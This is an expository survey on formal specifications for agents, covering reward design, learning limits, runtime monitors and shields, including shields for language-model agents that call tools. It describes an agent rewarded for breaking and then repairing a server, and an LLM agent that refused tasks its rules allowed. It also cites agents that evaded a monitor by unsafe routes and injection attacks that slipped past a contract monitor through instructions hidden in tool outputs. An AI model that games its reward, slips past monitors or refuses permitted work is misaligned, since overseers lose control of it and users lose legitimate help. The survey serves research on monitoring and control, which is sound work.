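The assumption fails altogether if sensors can be wrong, as the server's alarm can. It also fails if the agent never observes some fact about the world, such as whether a machine that has not yet crashed is sound. The intentions of a user or another agent are often hidden in this way.

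An engineer who controls the environment can sometimes create revelations, for instance by having a trusted program inspect the whole system at random times. The inspection has to cover every variable in the model, including those that do not appear in the specification. This is realistic for a server with a few dozen recorded states, but not for a robot among people.

In *REBA*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection for robots with continuous positions, which have neither a known finite model nor perfect revelations. Their planner treats a moment as an approximate revelation when the agent's estimate of its position is concentrated enough and the latest observation has added enough information. It builds a finite automaton from these moments and uses it to guide the search for actions. In patrolling and navigation tasks, the planner improved on the best existing methods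 by 17.0% to 47.4% on the main measures.

A planner can work well with approximate revelations, but the theorems for exact revelations no longer apply. An agent that treats 99.9% confidence as certainty may be wrong one time in a thousand. In the disk-check example, it would corrupt the data infinitely often and so satisfy the specification with probability 0. Chen and colleagues therefore bound the error and do not claim an almost-sure guarantee for the original problem.

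Revelations also help less when time is limited. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximising reward over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard for strongly revealing POMDPs, so this problem is no easier for them than for POMDPs in general. Even if every step reveals the state with probability 1/2, the agent may reach the end without any revelation, and its plan has to cover that case.

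The problem is merely NP-complete when the agent either sees the exact state or receives no information. Such an agent has no signals to respond to between revelations, so it can fix its actions in advance. But Bovy and colleagues also show that uncertainty about the probability of revelation can raise the complexity to PSPACE-complete. An engineer needs to know this probability to find the best result the agent can achieve by a deadline, but not to determine whether it can succeed almost surely over an unlimited time.

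## Training an agent to meet a specification

The methods described so far need a model that lists at least the possible transitions, but an agent without one can learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts in an unknown MDP, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Usually it maximises the expected discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It can also maximise the long-run average reward per step. Model-based methods estimate the transition probabilities and plan with the estimates, while model-free methods learn directly how good each action is.

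To train an agent on an omega-regular specification with reinforcement learning, a designer has to translate the specification into rewards. The translation is sound if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification.

### How a simple reward goes wrong

The obvious reward, positive for good events and negative for bad ones, can favour an agent that causes problems in order to fix them. Suppose the agent gets 100 for each repair and −1 for each outage, the amounts used in the tiger experiment, and that it can also cause outages. An agent that repeatedly breaks and repairs the server earns 99 per cycle, while one that never breaks it earns 0. Training on this reward favours the first agent, even though both satisfy the parity condition.

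A penalty of 101 for each outage fixes this problem, because the agent then loses 1 in every cycle. However, the reward still depends on how often good events happen, while the specification only requires that they never stop happening. Suppose the specification is GF backup and the agent can choose between two machines. The reliable one completes a backup every ten steps forever. The fast one is faulty with probability 1/2, in which case it never completes a backup, and otherwise it completes one at every step. At a reward of 1 per backup, the agent earns 0.1 per step with the reliable machine and an average of 0.5 with the fast one. It therefore picks the fast machine and satisfies the specification with probability 1/2 instead of 1.

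*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) describes a flaw in an earlier method by Sadigh and colleagues. That method rewards the agent for satisfying one pair of a Rabin condition, chosen in advance. In the counterexample, an agent starts in a corner of a two-by-two grid, and its first move takes it to one of two goal cells at random. It can satisfy the specification by staying in whichever goal it reaches. But a reward based on one pair rewards only one of the goals, so an agent that lands in the other moves on and risks entering the forbidden fourth cell. If both directions are equally likely, it succeeds with probability 2/3, although it could have succeeded with probability 1.

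### A small chance of success at each accepting step

Hahn and colleagues gave a translation that avoids both flaws.

1. Translate the specification into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton that gives correct values in MDPs. In their version, the automaton accepts a run if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often.
2. Run the automaton alongside the agent. The agent then acts in the product of the unknown MDP and the automaton, although nobody has written this product down. Any guess the automaton has to make becomes an extra action for the agent.
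3. Add a success state with no exit. At each accepting transition, move the run there with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a number slightly below 1. Otherwise, let the run continue as usual.
4. Pay 1 for each step in the success state and nothing elsewhere. The average reward then equals the probability of reaching success.

A run with infinitely many accepting transitions almost surely reaches success, as in Baier and colleagues' reduction of Büchi conditions to reachability. The time between accepting transitions makes no difference, so the agent now prefers the reliable machine.

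A run with only finitely many accepting transitions may also reach success by luck. For a memoryless policy on the product, let a be the probability of satisfying the specification, p(ζ) the probability of reaching success, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into the states it will keep visiting. Then

a ≤ p(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f.

There are finitely many deterministic policies of this kind, so there is a gap d between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once (1 − ζ) · f is below d for every such policy, a worse policy can no longer earn more reward than the best one by chance, so every policy that maximises the reward is optimal for the specification.

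Suppose a temporary machine makes ten backups and then breaks for good, while a permanent machine works forever with probability 1/2 and otherwise never works. With ζ = 0.9, the temporary machine reaches success with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the agent wrongly picks it. With ζ = 0.99, this probability drops to about 10%, and the agent picks the permanent machine. The agent's choice changes at ζ ≈ 0.933.

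Because f and d depend on the unknown probabilities, a designer cannot be sure that a given ζ is large enough. The one exception, in theory, is when some policy satisfies the specification almost surely. Any ζ then works, because only such policies reach success with probability 1.

In practice ζ matters even then. Hahn and colleagues tested the translation on 21 models with up to 122 states, using Q-learning, a standard model-free method. They confirmed the learned probabilities with a model checker that had full access to the models. One of the models offers a choice between two paths. The first has many accepting transitions but ends in a region without any, and the second leads to a region that satisfies the specification. After 20,000 episodes with a low ζ, the Q-learning estimates for the two paths were still equal, so the agent chose between them at random and satisfied the specification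 with probability 0.5. The estimate for the first path reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. But with such a high ζ, the agent has to make 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives any reward, so learning is slow.

### Average reward with memory

A sound translation of a specification into discounted rewards requires knowledge of the transition probabilities. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, cite a proof by Alur and colleagues that this requirement holds even for the specification "eventually reach the target". Average rewards avoid the risk of choosing a wrong discount factor. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, showed that specifications can be soundly translated into average rewards if the rewards can depend on the past.

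A reward that depends only on the current transition is not enough for some specifications. Suppose the server must migrate exactly once and then stay in normal operation forever. An agent that migrates once and an agent that never migrates have the same long-run average reward, because both spend almost all their time in the same loop. Any such reward that makes the first agent optimal therefore also makes the second optimal.

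Le and colleagues use a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads the run and sets the reward for each step. In the simpler version of their construction, the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step that the agent spends in a winning end component and 0 otherwise. With this rule alone, an agent in region A of the earlier migration example could wait forever during an outage and still receive the full reward, because it would stay inside the winning component. The machine therefore fixes one action for each state of the component, such as "repair" for an outage. If the agent ever takes a different action there, it receives no reward from then on.

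If the possible transitions are also unknown, the machine stores every transition seen and looks for winning components among those. At first it may reward the agent for a region that has an undiscovered exit. But an agent that keeps following the fixed actions almost surely discovers the exit eventually, and the machine then revises its list of winning components. Discovering a new transition also gives an agent that has strayed from the fixed actions another chance to earn rewards.

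Two facts make the translation sound:

- a policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of satisfying the specification;
- for every policy, some policy has an average reward at least as high as the first one's probability of satisfying the specification.

The best average reward therefore equals the value of the specification, with no ζ to choose. It follows that a policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the maximum satisfies the specification with a probability within 0.01 of the value.

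The drawback is that the machine can be very large. With 30 possible transitions, it may have to distinguish 2³⁰ (about a billion) sets of discovered transitions. If the designer can list the possible transitions in advance, the machine is only about as large as the automaton.

Le and colleagues also gave the first algorithm proven to learn optimal policies for all omega-regular specifications in the limit. In round k, it finds a policy within 1/k of optimal for a problem with discount factor 1 − 1/k, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². The expected number of failed rounds is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.6, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every policy it produces is optimal, but nobody can tell when that round has been reached. Kazemi and colleagues also use average rewards, in a model-free method for continuing tasks.

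### What rewards and specifications can express

A designer who knows what behaviour they want may not be able to express it as a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers tasks given as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of finite runs. For each kind, it shows that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, where a Markov reward depends only on the current state, action and next state.

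One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. A version for the server is "always restart in the same way". Suppose outages happen by day and by night, and the agent may use plain restarts for all of them or forced restarts for all of them, but must not mix the two. If a Markov reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then plain and forced restarts must be equally good by day and equally good by night. But then using plain restarts by day and forced ones by night is also optimal, even though it breaks the rule.

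An omega-regular specification can express this task if the labels record the agent's actions, because "never use both kinds of restart" is a safety property. A reward machine can express it too, since its state can record which kind came first.

Not all the counterexamples matter in practice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one in which no reward ranks two policies as required, because they differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. But Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward.

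They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known environment or reports that none exists. The algorithm does not help much when the environment is unknown, because a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating objectives by which rankings of memoryless policies each can produce. Three of their results show that LTL, discounted Markov rewards and average Markov rewards each miss something the other two can express. The examples in the table are for the server.

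| Preference | LTL | Discounted reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a policy that never fails is better than one with any fixed risk of permanent failure per step, and all such risks are equally bad | yes | no | yes |
| no outages are better than one a year, and one a year is better than one an hour | no | yes | yes |
| an outage at the first step is bad, and nothing else matters | yes | yes | no |

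Discounted rewards fail in the first row because a tiny change in a policy changes its expected discounted reward only slightly but can change its probability of never failing from 1 to 0. This happens when the risk of failure per step rises from zero to one in a billion. Adding memory to the discounted reward does not help.

The limit in the second row applies to every omega-regular specification. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single run, which either satisfies the specification or violates it. Each such policy therefore gets one of only two possible scores, so a specification cannot rank three of them in strict order.

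Maximising the probability of meeting a specification also cannot express the goal "succeed at least 99% of the time, with no preference beyond that". Subramani and colleagues show that no objective that scores each run and averages the scores can express such a threshold. They conclude that none of the 17 formalisms is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. A designer who cares about both permanence and frequency can require the specification first and then use a reward to choose among the policies that meet it.

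### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

Training can easily miss a rare but permanent failure. If a server has a one-in-a-million chance of failing for good at each step, an agent trained for 100,000 steps has a probability of (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%, of never seeing it fail. In an endless run, however, the server fails with probability 1.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this problem affects almost all of LTL. They used the standard criterion of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which the user picks an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.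 An LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether it holds. "Operation is normal for the first 100 steps" is learnable, but G ¬corrupted, F recovered and the response pattern are not.

The proof uses two worlds, each with two switches. One switch leads to permanent success with probability p per use, and the other leads to permanent failure with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The worlds differ only in which switch is which, and the formula is F success.

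Until something happens, the agent can only guess, so in at least one of the worlds it is wrong at least half the time. Nothing happens in N tries with probability (1 − p)^N. To be wrong with probability at most δ, the agent therefore needs ½ · (1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which means

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 tries if p is one in a thousand, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The worlds have the same few states whatever p is, so no bound based on the number of states alone can hold. Yang and colleagues also ran existing LTL learning algorithms on such worlds, and the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

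The theorem does not apply to discounted rewards because they give little weight to the distant future. If the server earns 1 per step while it is up and γ = 0.99, a one-in-a-million risk per step lowers the expected total by only about 0.01%. An agent can get close to the optimum without ever discovering the risk. Missing the risk is harmless if the server will be replaced after 1,000 steps, but not if it has to run indefinitely.

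Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, replied that the number of states is a poor measure of how hard an environment is. They added another measure, the ε-recurrence time T. For a fixed policy, this is the number of steps needed for the run to visit every state of some inescapable region twice with probability at least 1 − ε. The run up to that point shows how it will continue. For an MDP, T is the largest such time over all deterministic memoryless policies. Given T, their algorithm needs only polynomially many samples.

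1. Treat every state and action tried fewer than k times as if it led straight to success. This optimism makes the agent explore.
2. Compute the best policy for the estimated model.
3. Follow this policy for T steps from the start and update the estimates.
4. Stop when the policy can no longer reach an insufficiently tried action within T steps. Otherwise, return to step 2.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy is within 6ε of the optimum.

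This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the algorithm receives T as an input. For the server with the one-in-a-million risk and ε = 0.05, T is about three million steps, and anyone who knows this already knows how long a failure may take to appear. Perez and colleagues also show how to bound T if only the smallest transition probability is known, but for ten states and a smallest probability of 0.1, the bound is about 740 billion steps.

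The extra knowledge has to come from outside the training data, for instance from documented failure rates of hardware.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for this knowledge by repeatedly refining estimates of the unknown quantities. When the task is to reach a target, the resulting policies become exactly optimal in the limit. As with the algorithm of Le and colleagues, the guarantee does not cover any particular finite time.

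### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Chang and Bansal compared their own model-free method, Quasar, with Staged-PAC, the algorithm by Palasamudram and colleagues. The task was again to reach a target, and every omega-regular specification reduces to this task. Quasar is Q-learning without a discount factor. It keeps one estimate for each pair of state and action and moves it towards the estimate for the next state. The better version of Quasar waits until an episode ends and then updates the estimates backwards from the last step.

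Discounting normally makes the errors shrink at every update. Chang and Bansal prove that the errors also shrink without discounting if the agent cannot put off the end of an episode forever. The expected time to the end then takes the place of the discount factor.

The experiments used nine standard verification models, with a limit of 36 hours per run. For five of the models, the table gives the number of samples after which the error in the estimated success probability stayed below 0.01.

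| Model | States | Highest success probability | Quasar | Staged-PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 28 million |
| rabin.3 | 27,766 | 1 | 7 | 930 million |
| firewire | 623 | 1 | 215 | not reached |
| pacman | 498 | 0.551 | 10,000 | not reached |
| csma | 1,038 | 0.5 | 10 million | not reached |

Quasar's smallest sample counts make it look more efficient than it is. The first time it tries an action, it copies the estimate for the next state, so one successful episode sets every estimate along its path to 1, including the one at the start. In six of the nine models, the true value is 1. Where the true value was 0.551 or 0.5, Quasar needed thousands or millions of samples, though still fewer than Staged-PAC. Staged-PAC also computes upper and lower bounds on the value, whereas Quasar gives no indication of how far off its estimate may be.

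Quasar's guarantee also requires that the MDP have no end components before the final states. Chang and Bansal had to collapse such components in three of the nine models, a step that depends on knowing the possible transitions. They call learning in arbitrary MDPs the most pressing next step.

Methods that use neural networks aim for flexibility instead of guarantees. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) presents GenZ-LTL, which trains an agent on many tasks and then has it follow new LTL formulas one subgoal at a time, without retraining. The table compares GenZ-LTL with four earlier methods on three test formulas.

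| Method | Success, formula 1 | Success, formula 2 | Success, formula 3 | Highest violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 51% | 66% | 75% | 14% |
| GCRL-LTL | 87% | 90% | 72% | 9% |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 91% | 81% | 1% |
| RAD-embeddings | 96% | 90% | 86% | 8% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 100% | 96% | 0% |

GenZ-LTL did best on all three formulas and was the only method with no recorded violations on any of them. A 0% violation rate in finite tests is still compatible with a one-in-a-million risk of violation per step. Finite tests also leave some runs undecided. On the first formula, LTL2Action succeeded in 51% of runs and violated the formula in none, so the other 49% were undecided when the test ended.

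## Monitoring and correcting agents while they run

A trained agent may still violate its specification, and even an exact proof holds only for the model used in the proof. A designer can therefore add a monitor, a program that reads the run event by event and reports what the events so far establish about whether the run satisfies the specification. A designer can also add a shield, which changes the agent's actions.

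### What a finite beginning can settle

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL* introduced a scheme with three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every continuation of the events so far satisfies the specification, "false" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise.

| Specification | Verdict becomes true | Verdict becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬corrupted | never | at the first corruption |
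| F recovered | at the first recovery | never |
| ¬corrupted U backup | at a backup with no corruption before it | at a corruption with no backup before it |
| G(outage → F restored) | never | never |
| every outage ends within ten steps | never | ten steps after an outage, if no restoration has come |

A verdict of true or false is permanent, because any continuation of a longer beginning also continues the shorter one. The verdict for the response pattern G(outage → F restored) stays undecided forever, because a restoration or a new outage can always come later. The verdict for the server's parity condition also stays undecided, since no finite beginning affects that condition. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) uses the response pattern to show what a time limit adds.

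A monitor can use formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each event into what the rest of the run must satisfy. Suppose service must be restored within two steps of an outage. After an outage, the rest of the run must satisfy "restored ∨ X restored", along with the original rule. If the next event is normal operation rather than restoration, "restored" remains. If another normal event follows, the formula becomes false. Without the deadline, the outage leaves "F restored", which stays unchanged through any number of normal events. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves that progression is sound and complete for finite observations.

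A specification is monitorable if every finite beginning of a run has some finite extension that settles the verdict as true or false. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) credits the concept to Pnueli and Zaks. The response pattern is not monitorable, but the version with a deadline is, because any outage can be followed by ten steps without a restoration, which violates the specification.

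A monitor can miss some violations of a monitorable specification. For example, G ¬corrupted ∧ G(outage → F restored) is monitorable because a corruption at any point would make the verdict false. But the monitor can detect only corruptions, so it never reaches a verdict on an agent that ignores every outage without causing a corruption.

Deciding whether a Büchi automaton defines a monitorable specification is PSPACE-complete. A 2010 paper claimed the same for LTL formulas, but *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) lists that case as open.

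A monitor can reach more verdicts if it has a model of the system. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define verdicts relative to such a model, considering only continuations the system can produce. If a fire has destroyed the only backup, a monitor with such a model can report that F recovered is false.

### Safety shields

A safety shield blocks every action after which the agent could no longer guarantee the safety property. To build one, an algorithm marks the forbidden states, then repeatedly marks any state in which every action may lead to a marked one. The shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

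In region A of the migration example, the agent can repair an outage, force a restart or wait. A shield for G ¬corrupted blocks the forced restart because it may corrupt the data. But the shield doesn't intervene if the agent waits through every outage, even though its users then never get their service back.

Enforcing liveness is harder because no single action violates the specification. The agent violates it only by waiting forever, so the shield has to take the agent's history into account.

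### STARs, a shield that also enforces liveness

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, present shields that enforce any omega-regular specification on a policy that has already finished training. Each shield relies on a strategy template, which restricts the agent's choices in three ways:

- the agent must never take an unsafe action;
- it may take a "co-live" action only finitely often;
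- if it keeps returning to the states of a "live group" of actions, it must keep taking actions from that group.

Under the server's parity condition, forcing a restart in region A is co-live because the region has no backup and corruption must eventually stop. Repairing an outage forms a live group, and waiting is unrestricted. Every policy that follows this template satisfies the parity condition almost surely, whether it repairs at once or waits an hour first. An algorithm can compute the template from the possible transitions without using their probabilities.

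The shield reads the probabilities that the trained policy gives to the available actions and adjusts them at each step.

1. It sets the probability of every unsafe action to 0.
2. From each co-live action, it subtracts γ times the number of times the agent has taken it.
3. To each action in a live group, it adds γ times the number of visits to the group's states since the agent last took an action from the group.
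4. It replaces negative numbers with 0 and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. It sets every probability of at most θ to 0 and rescales again.

Suppose the trained policy waits during an outage with probability 0.90, repairs with 0.05 and forces a restart with 0.05. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.02, and no forced restart so far, the shield produces these probabilities:

| Outage steps since the last repair attempt | Wait | Repair | Force |
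|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| 20 | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| 440 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The agent cannot put off a repair forever. A single forced restart lowers that action's number to 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so the agent never forces another. The unshielded policy corrupts the data infinitely often and satisfies the parity condition with probability 0, which the shield raises to 1.

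An operator can change γ while the agent runs, for instance to send a robot to its charger when the battery is low. A smaller γ interferes less with the agent's original policy. Anand and colleagues prove that with small enough γ and θ, any finite history that can still lead to success remains almost as likely as under the original policy. If the agent can satisfy the specification from every state, small enough values also keep its discounted reward within any chosen margin of the original.

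The corresponding result for average reward requires, among other things, that the agent can reach every state from every other and can always trump a bad event. Under these conditions, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge, a policy that gives every action a positive probability satisfies the specification almost surely even without a shield. The shield then helps by making good events happen more often.

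They tested this on 383 random grids with 5 to 13 cells per side. A robot trained only for average reward also had to keep visiting a target region. The rewarding cells were far from the target in 189 grids and close to it in 194. Over 100,000 steps per grid, the shielded robot visited the target much more often than a robot whose policy they had only made more random, at a similar average reward. More randomness could not raise the number of visits beyond a low level. A larger γ brought more visits but less reward, and the trade-off was steeper on the grids with distant targets. They did not compare the shield with earlier ones because the closest tools were not accessible.

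### When the environment breaks its assumptions

A shield can fail when the environment behaves differently from the shield's model of it. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, address this with specifications that include explicit assumptions about the environment. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". Both the assumptions and the guarantees can contain an initial condition, rules for each step and GF conditions. An algorithm can build a controller from a GR(1) specification in polynomial time, whereas building one from a full LTL specification can take doubly exponential time.

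In the Minepump example, the pump must run after high water and stay off after methane, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never coincide. If they do, no action meets both guarantees.

Their system checks the assumptions at every step. When one fails, it pauses the agent and weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. If no controller can meet the guarantees under the weaker assumptions, it weakens the guarantees too and builds a new shield. For Minepump, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane.

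The second test used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to rescue divers before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but during the test it fell twice as fast below a certain level. The table gives the results under the changed conditions.

| Method | Minepump reward | Minepump success | Seaquest reward | Seaquest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
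| learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| agent with a fixed shield, original specification | −747 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| agent with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% | 59 | 100% |
| constrained policy optimisation, a method without a shield | −780 | 1% | 20 | 100% |

A fixed controller built from the repaired Minepump specification also succeeded every time, but its reward was only −1,018. In Seaquest, an agent whose shield used the repaired specification from the start earned a reward of 76, so having to discover the change may have reduced the reward somewhat.

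"Success" here means meeting the repaired guarantees. In Seaquest, the repair dropped the obligation to reach some of the divers, so a score of 100% does not mean that the agent met the original specification. The shield only blocks actions that would make the liveness goals impossible. Unlike STARs, it does not make the agent pursue those goals. Pausing the agent is also easier in a simulation than in a real setting such as a flooding mine.

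### Separate planners for separate objectives

New objectives can also arrive after deployment. In *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives*, Avni, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) give each objective its own planner. The planners share a known graph that has no randomness or opponents, and at every step a scheduler picks one planner to choose the next move.

Suppose a robot has to keep visiting both ends of a corridor, and a scheduler chooses between two planners at each step. One planner always moves the robot left and the other always moves it right. If the scheduler alternates between them, the robot can step back and forth in the middle forever. If the scheduler tosses a fair coin each time, the robot makes a random walk and almost surely visits both ends infinitely often.

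A random scheduler is not always enough. A planner might keep the robot next to its target and move it in only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This works if the planner is alone, but another planner may have moved the robot away at all but finitely many of those steps. Avni and colleagues therefore propose conventions that every planner follows without knowing the others' objectives.

- For Büchi objectives, which require something to happen infinitely often, it is enough that every planner has finite memory.
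- For co-Büchi objectives, which require bad events to stop, each planner guesses a path that ends in a suitable loop. If another planner leaves that path, it guesses again at random. Eventually all the guesses almost surely agree. A planner has to know whether the scheduler picked it.
- For parity objectives, each planner also has to know which planner the scheduler picked.
- For safety objectives, the planners tell one another which actions they consider safe, and the chosen planner picks an action that is safe for all of them.

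An engineer can then add a Büchi objective to a running robot by adding a planner, without changing the existing ones, as long as some path satisfies all the objectives. STARs can also take on new objectives at runtime by combining templates, but Avni and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation.

Their own method makes the robot take longer to reach its destination. In a corridor of 100 cells, a robot with a single plan gets from one end to the other in 99 steps, while the random walk takes almost 10,000 on average.

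### Language-model agents that call tools

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "book a flight from Toronto to Chicago". The calls and their results form a run. A program between the model and its tools can check each call before it executes.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the sequence of an agent's calls. One rule requires a customer-service agent to identify the user before opening an order, and to open only that user's orders. Agent-C reads the calls and their results, and can query the shop's database. A logic solver checks whether a proposed call would break a rule, and if it would, the model has to generate another.

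On simulated retail and airline tasks, the share of conversations that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose less, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The agents still failed about 25% and 29% of the tasks, respectively, without breaking any rule.

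In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write rules as contracts, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. The contracts' formulas use a fixed set of tests that need no language model, such as whether the agent called a tool, whether an argument matches a pattern or how many calls the agent has made. They tested their system, ContrAgent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service domains.

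| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| no rules | 91% | 32% |
| rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| a second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The agent that read the rules in its prompt often refused tasks that the rules allowed, and these refusals increased with the number of rules. ContrAgent avoids most of them because it intervenes only when a call would break a contract.

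In October 2026, the STARs group applied its approach to language models in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026). MENTOR starts from a manual in plain language, such as a company's travel rules. Language models translate the manual once into temporal formulas and constraints on the arguments of calls. An algorithm then computes a strategy template, which shows at each point which calls are unsafe and which make progress. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR blocks the call, cites the rule and suggests the distance check. If MENTOR can access the model's word probabilities, it can also use a counter, as in STARs, to raise the probability of calls that make progress.

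Some events appear only in free text, for example when a tool describes a distance in a sentence. MENTOR uses another language model to turn this text into labels. The next table gives the share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded, with and without the shield.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
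| Retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
| Airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

The shield helped in every case, but even the best result leaves almost a quarter of the tasks with at least one failed attempt.

Shields of this kind miss harm that involves no suspicious tool call. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that hid instructions in tool outputs, and 82% of the attacks ContrAgent missed contained no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent, and others took effect through its written answer.

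Blocking unsafe calls is not enough to get a task done. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and describes one in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the review gives seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest certainty rating. ContrAgent and MENTOR may do better because they give agents feedback on what to do next. In the MENTOR experiments, agents under rival guards often repeated the same blocked call.

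### Obligations still open when a task ends

Almost all of this work treats a run as finite. Dantas and colleagues define an agent's plan as a finite sequence and check it under finite-trace semantics, in which "eventually" means "before the end". ContrAgent and MENTOR do the same. Agent-C enforces safety properties, whose violations occur within a finite number of steps and cannot be undone by later ones. None of them uses priorities or an acceptance condition for infinite runs.

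This is a sensible choice for a task that ends, because whether the run satisfies the response pattern is decided by the time the task ends. For example, if a confirmation must follow every refund, the run violates the pattern if it ends with a refund still unconfirmed.

- ContrAgent treats the contract as still active. At the end of the session it reminds the agent, and if no confirmation follows, the contract fails.
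- MENTOR refuses the call that ends the task while any duty is open. It gives up after a preset number of calls, so it cannot force the agent to succeed.
- RAS-Eval, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling*, checks finished runs. It repeats the final state forever, as Alpern and Schneider did for programs that stop, so the missing confirmation counts as a violation.

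The approach works less well for an agent with no natural end. An engineer could cut the server's run into days and check each one separately, but an outage at 11:59 p.m. would then have to be fixed within a minute. GF normal and FG normal also become equivalent on a finite trace, because both hold exactly when the last event is normal. A server that fails every hour but works at midnight therefore satisfies both. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) calls it ad hoc to judge an unfinished run as if it were complete. For an agent with no natural end, a deadline or a shield like STARs is a better choice than an artificial end.

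### Errors in translation

A shield enforces the formula as written, even if it differs from what the rule's author meant. MENTOR's travel manual requires a distance check before any booking. If the formula leaves out the route, a check for Toronto to Chicago also permits a booking from Toronto to Montreal, and the log shows full compliance. An error can also make a rule too strict. The correct formula forbids bookings until a distance check occurs, but does not require the check to occur. The "until" of standard LTL does require it, so the agent would have to check a distance even when it had nothing to book, and MENTOR would not let it finish until it did.

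Such errors may be common. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of plain-language descriptions into PDDL, a language for planning problems. These figures do not carry over directly to temporal logic or to newer models. But even a small error rate can make a mistake likely when there are many rules. If a manual has 20 rules and each translation is correct with probability 95%, independently of the others, all 20 are correct with probability 36%.

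To find errors, MENTOR has one language model write formulas while another writes example runs and labels each as compliant or not. The two revise their work until the formulas and labels agree or they reach a limit on the number of rounds. Agreement is useful evidence but not proof, because both models may misread an ambiguous rule in the same way. When weaker models did the translation, compliance dropped. ContrAgent translates each formula back into plain language for a person to review, and a reviewer who knows the rule may notice that the route is missing.
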